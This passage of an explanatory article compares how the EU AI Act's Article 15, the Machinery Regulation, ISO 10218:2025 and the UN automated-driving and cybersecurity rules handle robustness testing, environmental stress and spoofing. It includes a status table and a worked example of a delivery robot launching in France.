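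Article 15 will still apply directly to some other products, including certain medical robots, from 2 August 2028. Robots of a model already on sale by then can stay exempt unless the design changes significantly. For high-risk uses that the act lists separately, such as some biometric systems, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027.

Laboratories also lack agreed European standards for much of this work. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026. By then, they had published one harmonised standard, on how companies manage quality, and were still developing the rest.

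### Factory robots and self-driving vehicles

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the finished installation. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A maker or installer can check compliance itself or hire a laboratory to do so. The methods include document review, inspection and practical tests. The standard addresses electromagnetic interference, and the 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements where a breach could affect safety. It does not require a trial with false lidar echoes. It also excludes service robots that the public can approach, such as pavement delivery robots.

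The United Nations rules on automated driving, approved in June 2026, come in two versions because countries have different approval systems. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a government authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles. The same evidence from simulations, track tests and road tests may therefore go to an outside examiner in one country but stay with the manufacturer in another until a regulator asks for it. The version for countries with government approval could take effect around the start of 2027, after a six-month objection period.

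Both versions require manufacturers to define the conditions in which a vehicle can drive itself, including weather. Simulation counts as evidence if the manufacturer can show it is credible, but it does not replace physical tests. A separate UN cybersecurity regulation, No. 155, lists false satellite navigation messages among the threats that manufacturers must consider. The approval authority or its chosen laboratory must also test a sample of the manufacturer's protections, sometimes together with the manufacturer.

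| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Who assesses | Environmental stress | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Usually the maker; a notified body for some learned safety functions | General requirement, no set levels | Included in a general requirement on malicious attempts |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet in application | Depends on the product and use | Faults in the system's surroundings | Inputs designed to cause errors |
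| ISO 10218:2025 | Published, voluntary | The maker, the installer or an outsider | Names electromagnetic interference | General cybersecurity requirements |
| UN automated driving rules | Approved, but the government-approval version is not yet in force | A government authority or the maker, depending on the country | Weather limits that the maker defines | False satellite messages, under Regulation No. 155 |

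Suppose a company wants to start selling the delivery robot described earlier, and its first market is France in March 2027. The robot would probably count as machinery. The company could assess the robot itself if a conventional laser scanner handles emergency stops, but a notified body might have to take part if a neural network handles them. The Machinery Regulation would not require the company to publish the results or to test the robot at a specified fog density in either case.
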